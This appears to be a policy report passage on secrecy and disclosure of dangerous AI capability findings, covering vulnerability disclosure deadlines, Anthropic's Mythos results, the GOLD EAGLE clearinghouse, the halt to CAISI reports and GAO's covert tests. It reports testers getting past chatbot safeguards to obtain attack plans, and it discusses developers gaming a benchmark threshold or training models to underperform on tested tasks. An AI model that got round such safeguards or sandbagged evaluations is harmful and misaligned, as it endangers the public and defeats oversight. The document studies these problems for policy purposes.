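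California requires companies to keep redacted information for five years, but a company without secure storage may not be able to keep Restricted Data lawfully. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may override some state rules on nuclear information, in which case secrecy would take priority. However, their argument concerned an earlier California bill, and no court has tested it.

Zhang and Henderson go further, arguing that a developer whose model produces protected information would probably be liable under the Act. They point out that Warren inferred "reason to believe" largely from the harm that publication could cause, and that AI companies have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their models. Their argument probably overstates the legal risk for a company that reports a result promptly. *The Progressive* had received explicit warnings from the department and still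 intended to publish. A developer that has never seen what a user got from its model is in a different position, and treating public warnings as proof of guilty knowledge would discourage companies from issuing them.

The company can still do part of the evaluation itself. For its o1 model, OpenAI used 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear topics and another 87 that required expert knowledge. It concluded that the model with its safeguards could not meaningfully help develop nuclear or radiological weapons. But OpenAI acknowledged that it could not properly assess some steps because it had used no classified information or Restricted Data. It said a comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department.

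An uncleared company can measure its model's general knowledge, check whether the model refuses certain requests and, with suitable indicators, watch for worrying conversations. It needs the government to judge whether a sensitive answer is correct, and even a yes or no might be secret. Hiring a retired weapons scientist would not remove that need, because the scientist might know whether the answer was right but could not lawfully tell colleagues who lack clearances.

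Large companies can probably get that help through their contacts in government. Zhang and Henderson want a clear process for smaller developers, with published guidance on when a model raises these questions. The need is greatest before a developer releases a model's weights. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights themselves might be Restricted Data if anyone could extract protected information from them. With a hosted model, the developer could filter the answers, and perhaps only the answers would be secret. Once the weights are public, a finding that they contain Restricted Data would come too late and show everyone which model to download.

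## Software flaws found by AI and time-limited secrecy

Restricted Data has no expiry date, but security researchers who find a software flaw usually set a publication date when they report it to the maker. They wait a fixed number of weeks and then publish, often whether or not the maker has repaired the flaw. In 2026 AI models began finding flaws much faster than people could fix them, and both Google and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines.

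### How coordinated disclosure works

The custom is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. CERT/CC, a US centre that mediates between researchers and software makers, follows roughly these steps:

1. A researcher reports a flaw. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to help.
2. CERT/CC contacts the maker and starts an embargo, during which those who know the details keep them private. It usually lasts 45 days from the first attempt at contact, even if the maker never replies.
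3. The maker develops and tests a fix, or patch. Where possible, companies that use the flawed code in their own products receive the patch privately.
4. CERT/CC or the maker gives the flaw a CVE number, a standard identifier, and CERT/CC sends both sides a draft notice.
5. On the agreed date they publish a description of the flaw and tell users how to get the patch.

CERT/CC announced the 45-day rule in October 2000. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues against both a shorter deadline and a longer one. Large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, so a shorter deadline would not help. But if nobody publishes responsibly, researchers often feel they have to release the details themselves to force the maker to act. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard.

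Project Zero, Google's team that searches for software flaws, has better evidence that deadlines work. Google's researchers had let makers choose the publication date for over a decade. Project Zero (2019) explains that many fixes took more than six months and some never came, so it set a limit of 90 days. By July 2025, it had reported 2,131 flaws, and makers had patched 95.5% of them before it published the details. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so the deadline may have sped up some repairs partly by delaying others.

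Deadlines also make sense because others may already know about the flaw. Google (2015) argued that when its researchers find a flaw in a high-profile product, advanced attackers often already know about it.

CERT/CC and Project Zero disagree about who else should know about a flaw during an embargo. CERT/CC may tell anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, including operators of critical infrastructure. Project Zero generally refuses requests for early access because it has seen early sharing increase the risk of leaks, slow down patches and lead to inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

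Under a trial announced by Willis (2025), Project Zero publicly names the maker and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, but withholds the technical details. It reasons that all complex software has flaws, so news of one more is of little use to an attacker. A similar announcement about an AI model would reveal more, since most models do not give real help with weapons.

### Why the deadlines are shrinking

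| Policy | Normal deadline after the report | Wait after a patch | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None fixed | Usually shorter |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days | 7 days |
| Project Zero, from November 2026 | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | None | 7 days |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days | 7 days |
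| Anthropic, reports from January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 30 days | 7 days |

Project Zero's reasoning, as Silvanovich explains in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), is that AI has made it more likely that several people, including attackers, will find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports more rediscovery but gives no rate.

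If others find a flaw at a constant rate of *λ* per month, the chance that someone has found it after *t* months is 1 − e^(−*λt*). At a rate of 0.05, that chance is 5% after 30 days and 14% after 90. At 0.3, it is 26% after 30 days and 59% after 90, so by the end of a 90-day embargo someone else has probably found the flaw, while the people who could protect themselves still don't know about it.

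Attackers can also study a patch to work out what it repairs. Silvanovich now treats the time between a patch and an attack as roughly zero. Project Zero has dropped its 30-day wait and now publishes on the deadline. Details of a flaw patched on day 90 used to appear on day 120 and now appear on day 90. If the patch came on day 47, the details used to appear on day 77 and now also appear on day 90.

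Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing details of a flaw, so that users have time to install the patch. Its own tests weaken the case for waiting, because its model wrote working attacks from little more than a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it.

The two policies also treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but the expected damage also depends on severity, which is a reason to repair the worst flaws sooner. However, a shorter deadline for severe flaws also means that the worst unrepaired ones become public first.

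Project Zero is moving in stages because software makers warned that a sudden change would expose users to unpatched flaws and that companies unable to meet a deadline might stop trying to meet it.

### What Anthropic reported about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash machines remotely.

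Given a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls Mythos Preview's exploits "usable attacks", but the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so they would not have worked unmodified against an ordinary user. In a separate case, Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that escaped the sandbox.

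Anthropic's engineers also reported informally that some of them with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. No comparison group worked without the model, so their account shows that novices can succeed with it but not how much it helped.

### The limited release

Anthropic gave the model to a selected group under a programme called Project Glasswing so that defenders could repair important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic (2026) named partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Schneier on Security put the total at roughly 50 organisations. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company would not release the model publicly until safeguards could control its most dangerous abilities.

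The partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), they had asked for this themselves, partly because they feared attackers would target known participants. Lawmakers and others objected that smaller organisations would lose out. In May, Anthropic began letting partners share findings with outsiders, including open-source maintainers and the public, if they followed responsible disclosure standards.

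Governments can also change such a list. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported that the US government used export controls to recall the successor model, Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic released it to vetted defenders in June. It later reported that the government had lifted the controls on 30 June and had warned that it could reimpose them. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access through the company's security product.

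Anthropic chose what to publish and what to withhold differently for the April finding than for its biology results. It published the headline, the comparisons with older models and, unusually, most of the elicitation method. Carlini and colleagues describe how they isolated the software, what they asked the model to do, and how they split the work between copies of it and filtered the results. They withheld the flaws, over 99% of which had no patch. Publishing the method was less risky than it would be in biology because outsiders could not use the model. But the method also works with weaker public models, which Carlini and colleagues encouraged defenders to use.

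### Hashes as proof for later

Withholding almost every flaw made the company's claims hard to check, so Carlini and colleagues published 15 cryptographic hashes with their article. Each hash is the fingerprint of a secret document that describes a flaw or contains an exploit. The researchers computed the hashes with a public formula called SHA-3 and promised to publish the documents after the embargo, when anyone can run the same formula and compare the results.

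Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the document or find a different document that gives the same hash. A match therefore proves that the researchers had that exact document when they published the hash.

Anthropic later extended the method to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026. Before the company notifies a maintainer, an entry shows only the hash and a date. Once the maintainer is notified, the entry adds severity ratings, and when the disclosure window closes, it names the software and the type of flaw. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic explains how to verify an entry and promises never to remove a hash.

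The proof is limited, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the hashed file could even be empty. The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared, so an outsider needs an old copy of the page to confirm a date. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, readers see the hash and date but cannot tell whether the report was a mistake, a duplicate or something embarrassing.

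A hash also does not force anyone to publish. A few weeks after the dashboard's launch, the security firm VulnCheck found that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without being published, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were overdue and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. The ledger let outsiders notice the delay, which they could not have done with a private list.

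AI developers could use the same method for biological tests, but they should add a long random string to the document before hashing it and reveal both later. Without the string, an attacker could guess the few likely versions of a short statement such as "the model passed the threshold" and check each one against the hash.

### Too many reports

Most open-source software depends on maintainers, who may be volunteers with little time. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for all its models' findings up to 2 November:

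| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Only about one in eight reported flaws had a patch. Some reports were recent, and some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without Anthropic noticing. The company sent 3,225 of the reports directly, without having the outside firms check them, so some of those may be false alarms.

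The firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than they had passed on to maintainers. Some of those were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it has left many real ones unreported because it lacks the capacity. The deadline for each flaw starts when it is reported, so an unreported flaw can stay secret indefinitely. Pacing the reports avoids overloading maintainers, but it also lengthens the time that flaws actually stay secret.

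Short deadlines are harder to meet when many flaws are reported at once. A project that can repair two flaws a week would need ten weeks to repair 20, so it would meet a 90-day deadline but miss a 30-day one.

Anthropic tries to reduce the load on maintainers by agreeing on a pace with them before sending many reports, and by including a suggested patch where it can. Its *OSS Scanner*, which describes a service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them, acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed. Larger organisations may prefer to receive many findings at once. Anthropic says the browser maker Mozilla encouraged it to submit all its Firefox findings in bulk without validating each one.

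### GOLD EAGLE

The US government tried to organise this flow with a clearinghouse. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days from 2 June to form one with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the National Cyber Director. Its job is to check reported flaws, prioritise repairs and patch distribution, and stop organisations from duplicating each other's scans. A separate part of the order created a classified threshold for models' cyber abilities.

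The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, in mid-July and said it had already begun to receive and rank flaws. In August, CISA and the Treasury added software to screen and organise submissions, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes the initiative as a way to coordinate repairs rather than order them. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, but SC Media noted that the government had not named the agency in charge of daily operations or explained how it would protect sensitive data. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*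 (2026) added that companies did not yet know how to join or what rules would govern sharing.

Those gaps matter to anyone thinking of submitting a flaw. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity lawyer who warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by doing so. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) said in July that the main legal protections for companies that share cyber information were due to expire on 30 September. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that attackers might target the clearinghouse because it would hold so much sensitive data in one place. It also said the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

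The NSA, which takes part in the project, also spies on foreign networks, where unpatched flaws are useful. The order sets no time limit for passing a submitted flaw to the software's maker and does not forbid agencies from using the flaw first.

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts call the government's promises overblown but say the project could help organisations decide what to patch first. The clearinghouse has got further than the bird flu channel, which no agency would agree to run.

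### Where the analogy breaks down

Coordinated disclosure works because somebody owns the flawed code and can change it. Once users install the patch, the details are much less dangerous and the embargo can end. With an AI model's capability, there may be no owner who can change it and no patch to install.

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at writing patches. Anthropic did not train it specifically to attack software. Filters and access limits leave the underlying ability in place, and later models will probably have it too.

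The people who can reduce the harm may also work outside the organization that controls the model. Maintainers of hundreds of open-source projects had to repair the flaws that Anthropic's models found, and they had no control over the models. After a biology finding, health agencies and suppliers of laboratory materials might have to make the useful repairs, and an embargo that lasts until "the fix" would then have no clear end.

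Anthropic's conduct reflects this difference. It applied deadlines to the individual flaws and published the general finding about the model on the first day. To control the capability, it limited who could use the model and set no date for lifting the limits.

Project Zero's new rule may suit capability findings better than the traditional one, because it ends secrecy on a fixed day regardless of any patch. But its argument for publishing unrepaired flaws is harder to apply to capability findings. Project Zero reasoned before 2026 that one published flaw is usually only part of a working attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could find other flaws. AI has already weakened that argument for software: Mythos Preview built one complete exploit in under a day for less than $2,000. A full record of how a model helped with a pathogen might need even less added to it to cause harm.

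Hardware flaws are a closer comparison, because makers cannot easily change chips they have already sold. Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, and it publicly records such exceptions. A deadline for a capability finding could similarly force the holder either to publish more of the finding or to state publicly that it needs more time. The secrecy might end earlier if a comparable model became freely available.

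### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, want to adapt software disclosure to general-purpose AI. They define a flaw broadly enough to include safety problems as well as security holes, and make three proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that developers can reproduce and rank the problems.
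- Developers should run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and promise not to punish or sue researchers who test in good faith.
- A shared coordination centre should pass reports to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

Developers' terms of service often prohibit the behaviour that a tester has to try, so a well-meaning researcher can lose an account for doing this work. The promise of legal protection, or safe harbour, would address this. It would also help academics outside the Frontier Model Forum agreement, who can send findings in but receive none.

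Experience with software suggests that a standard form would make reports easier to compare but would not give a small developer the staff to read thousands of them. A coordination centre would face the leaks and disputes over membership that led Project Zero to refuse early sharing, and it would hold the most useful jailbreaks for many models. Sending each report only to the affected developers would reduce the damage from a leak, but someone must first test which models are affected.

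The broad definition of a flaw also makes it harder to agree on when a developer has fixed one. Silvanovich reports that for ordinary code, Project Zero often exchanges several messages with a maker before they agree on this. Chance makes agreement harder for AI models, because the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. Suppose a prompt gets past a model's safeguards in 3% of attempts and the developer's repair does nothing. A tester who tries it 50 times would still have about a 22% chance of never getting past the safeguards (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). A report form would therefore need to record how often a problem occurs, and the developer and the researcher would have to agree on what rate counts as fixed.

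A safe harbour is hardest to write for research on dangerous capabilities. A researcher who tests whether a model helps with a weapon has to ask for that help, and may receive material that is hazardous or, in the nuclear case, possibly illegal to pass on. Developers could protect vetted researchers who follow agreed storage rules, but many of the outsiders Longpre and colleagues want to protect would then have to apply for permission before testing.

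## The classified US benchmark and the halt to public test reports

In June 2026 the US government ordered a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. Within days, officials reportedly told the government's main public testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop issuing its reports. CAISI is separate from the cybersecurity agency CISA and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025.

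### What CAISI published before June 2026

CAISI used to publish findings about Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned that security weaknesses and censorship could harm application developers, consumers and national security. Two months later, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered another Chinese model.

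The most detailed of these reports was NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), released on 1 May. V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The table shows the share of tasks that three of the models solved on five of those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
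|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a subset |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No, but a few outsiders may have seen them | 79% | 63% | 46% |

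To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students and questions at the same time. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))).

CAISI fitted these numbers to the test results and put the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

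CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own results had shown it matching models only two months old. DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report, while CAISI fixed its list before seeing the results. V4 Pro may also have seen some of the public questions in training. The table can't fully separate these explanations, but V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so secret questions account for only part of the difference.

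The report included most of what readers would need to check it: the uncertainty of the overall scores, the computing budgets, the settings and the hardware. CAISI withheld the PortBench tasks and promised a fuller description later. The published details were fairly easy to release because CAISI had tested the models without human participants, and none of the nine benchmarks measured help with biological or chemical weapons.

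The clearest public account of who used the reports comes from a supporter, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. He wrote that the DeepSeek research helped AI researchers, developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. That describes the intended audience, but there is little public evidence of how many of them changed their plans because of the research.

CAISI also tested American models before release, under agreements with companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every leading developer. The public record was therefore lopsided even before the halt. The model evaluations NIST lists from June 2025 onwards are of Chinese systems.

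### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, has only a consulting role, and the section does not mention CAISI. As set out in the Federal Register, the scheme works as follows:

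1. The agencies develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA director determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
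4. The developer and the government choose the partners that will get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and public release may follow much later. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

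The threshold concerns cyber capabilities only. A model could give a novice serious help with a pathogen and still fall below it.

The agencies must share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order sets no test for what is appropriate and no deadline, and it does not mention the public. It is also unclear who decides what to share. The order's next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. That phrase most naturally refers to the threshold, but Budd interprets it in his letter as covering sharing as well.

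Classification restricts sharing further. Under the 2009 order on national security secrets, a company's engineers could see a classified assessment of their own model only if they had clearances and a need to know. The NSA could write a version at a lower classification level, as the nuclear security agency did with its list of risk indicators. Without one, a developer might learn that its model is covered but not which ability put it over the threshold, so it would not know which safeguard to strengthen. The assessment could also stay secret for the default ten years.

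The order is more specific about protecting what companies hand over, and requires that government access to a model come with confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections. Even so, the Congressional Research Service expected participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. It also saw possible gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the criteria are narrow, or 30 days are too few to find the risks. The government has not published the framework it designed under this section.

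### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the account and names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

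The reported reason was growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The administration does not appear to have published the instruction or defended it in detail. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

Section 3 does not require such a halt. The order creates a new classified process and does not change CAISI's existing work. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the newspaper called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A contest between agencies could therefore explain the pause as well as a security concern could, and both motives may have been present. The week before, OpenAI had called for strengthening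 CAISI.

### The case for secrecy

Officials have not publicly argued for secrecy, but there is a reasonable case for it. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. DeepSeek's results are at least consistent with this. An NSA benchmark could also contain attack techniques or unpatched flaws that would be dangerous to publish regardless of how models scored.

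A public threshold encourages a different kind of gaming. Suppose random error moves a test score by about one point, and a model's true score is one point above the threshold. A single test would put it below the threshold about 16% of the time. If the developer submitted five slightly different versions of equal ability, at least one would score below the threshold about 58% of the time, and the developer could release that version. A developer could also train a model to do worse on the kind of task the test measures while keeping most of its ability.

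These arguments are much stronger for keeping the tasks secret than for keeping the threshold secret. The government could defeat the five-version trick by counting the highest score. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that wants to avoid designation can decline to take part instead of gaming the benchmark. A secret threshold also prevents an honest developer from estimating in advance whether its model will be covered and planning its release around the 30 days.

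Secrecy might also protect people by keeping results from attackers. A criminal could use a ranking of models by hacking ability to choose which one to try first. This matters most for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, but the government kept publishing about these models.

### Objections from Congress and outside government

On 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He praised the NSA's expertise and accepted the need to protect infrastructure, but argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI had earned the trust of leading American developers.

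That argument is strongest for models like DeepSeek's, which foreign companies have already released and anyone can test. It is weaker for an American company's unreleased model, because a public report could reveal commercial plans or alert attackers to a weakness before the developer had fixed it. Companies that expected this might stop volunteering for tests.

The objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies even if every result stays classified. The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside has the authority and expertise to catch a mistake. The order requires the director to consult other officials on the decision, but nothing requires anyone to repeat the tests. A threshold set too low would delay harmless models, and one set too high would let dangerous models through unexamined.

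The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and suitable staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared government officials would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get early access to the most advanced models, because no public criteria exist now.

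This would be a partial improvement. The proposed assessors work under contract to the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency whose judgement they would be checking. They would also need time, and the whole government review lasts at most 30 days. The public would still have to trust the testers, but there would be two sets of them instead of one.

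### What came out after the halt

On 17 July, five weeks after the reported instruction, CAISI released a full evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) summarises the 21-page document, NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The full document reveals more than the May report on DeepSeek and covers safeguards as well as ability. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that required it to build working exploits. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models CAISI tested.

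CAISI kept those biological questions private and scored only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. This scoring limits what the result can prove, since a detailed answer may be wrong, but it also means nobody can use the published scores to confirm a hazardous fact. The headline still carries some attention hazard.

The same document gives cyber scores for American models for comparison. On ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Claude Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points, GPT-5.5 41%, Claude Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. CAISI tested versions of the American models with some of the companies' safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot use. So after the halt, the government published a ranking of US models by hacking ability that outsiders could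 not have produced. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such scores are too dangerous to release.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute, followed on 23 July. On 17 September CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and rated it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites that assessment alongside the company's own tests, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so a government result that points the same way gives readers stronger evidence than the company's tests alone.

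In the autumn the office was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after the president's preferred term for AI. On 8 November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and the head of NIST is its acting director.

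The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking why in August. The claim that it had stopped publishing is too strong, given the three reports on Chinese models. It is hard to tell from outside what the halt removed, because CAISI was already publishing little about American models before June and readers can't notice the absence of a report they never knew about. The centre's published reports cover Chinese models and, at most, include American ones for comparison.

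NIST has also kept publishing guidance on method. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, is a draft guide to measuring uplift from super intelligence ("SI"), open for comment until 22 February 2027. Outsiders may soon have an official standard for running uplift studies but no access to the government's own results.

### DualChem

Some of the centre's work now reaches the public through a partner. On 28 October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of how models handle chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. It is the first benchmark from a research agreement the two organisations announced in February 2025, and the government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts curated 600 questions, evaluators with doctorates reviewed them, and Scale ran about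 30 leading models on them.

The models were generally right about half the time, and the best model was right about 67% of the time. They often disagreed with experts about how risky a question was. Even when a model recognised that a question could be misused, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

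Scale published the headline results and described the types of questions, but withheld the data so that developers could not train on it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar approach for biology. The results do not measure uplift in the strict sense, because Scale scored the models' answers rather than the work of people using them. When asked about other work with the centre, Fenkell said Scale could not share details.

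### The audit office's covert tests

On 18 November, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress and doesn't answer to the White House, released *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). The GAO reported that its staff had obtained feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring. Two of the platforms helped plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two helped plan an attack on the electrical grid.

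Each plan took less than 12 hours. The platforms' safeguards refused requests, removed material or suspended accounts, but GAO's staff got past them with common techniques. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable. None of the information was new, but according to GAO the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months, the same danger that Judge Warren saw in the *Progressive* article. GAO had no comparison group, so the time saved is only an estimate.

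GAO named all four companies but reported the results under the letters A to D. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO assigned both the letters and the scenarios at random, so readers cannot match a plan to a platform. The main conclusion still applies to every company, since all four platforms produced a feasible attack plan. The letters make it harder for an attacker to pick the best tool for a particular attack. They also prevent customers from comparing the products, though one scenario per platform would have made for a poor comparison anyway.

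The report drew a public warning from Senator Maggie Hassan, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO had published the kind of result that the June instruction was reportedly meant to keep back, and it named the American products involved. It did not disclose which platform produced which plan, and it released the report a month after the report's date.

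### The export controls on two Anthropic models

The week the halt became public, the government used test results, or something like them, to take two models off the market. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reported on 13 June that Anthropic would disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after the government imposed export controls on them. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a newsletter article, the government had allowed only citizens to use the models. Anthropic probably switched them off for everyone because a company that sells access over the internet cannot easily check each user's citizenship. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

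The government cited national security concerns, but the evidence behind them is not public. NIST's list includes no evaluation of either model, and the classified benchmark was not due until 1 August, so the completed section 3 process is very unlikely to have produced the decision. The Congressional Research Service wrote in July that the government had required Anthropic to suspend a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities", but it cited no test.

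Anthropic's public account in April of Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software makes the government's concern plausible. It doesn't explain why officials acted three days after Mythos 5's release to vetted defenders, when selected companies had already had Mythos Preview for two months. It also doesn't explain why officials judged less than three weeks later that the controls could be lifted.

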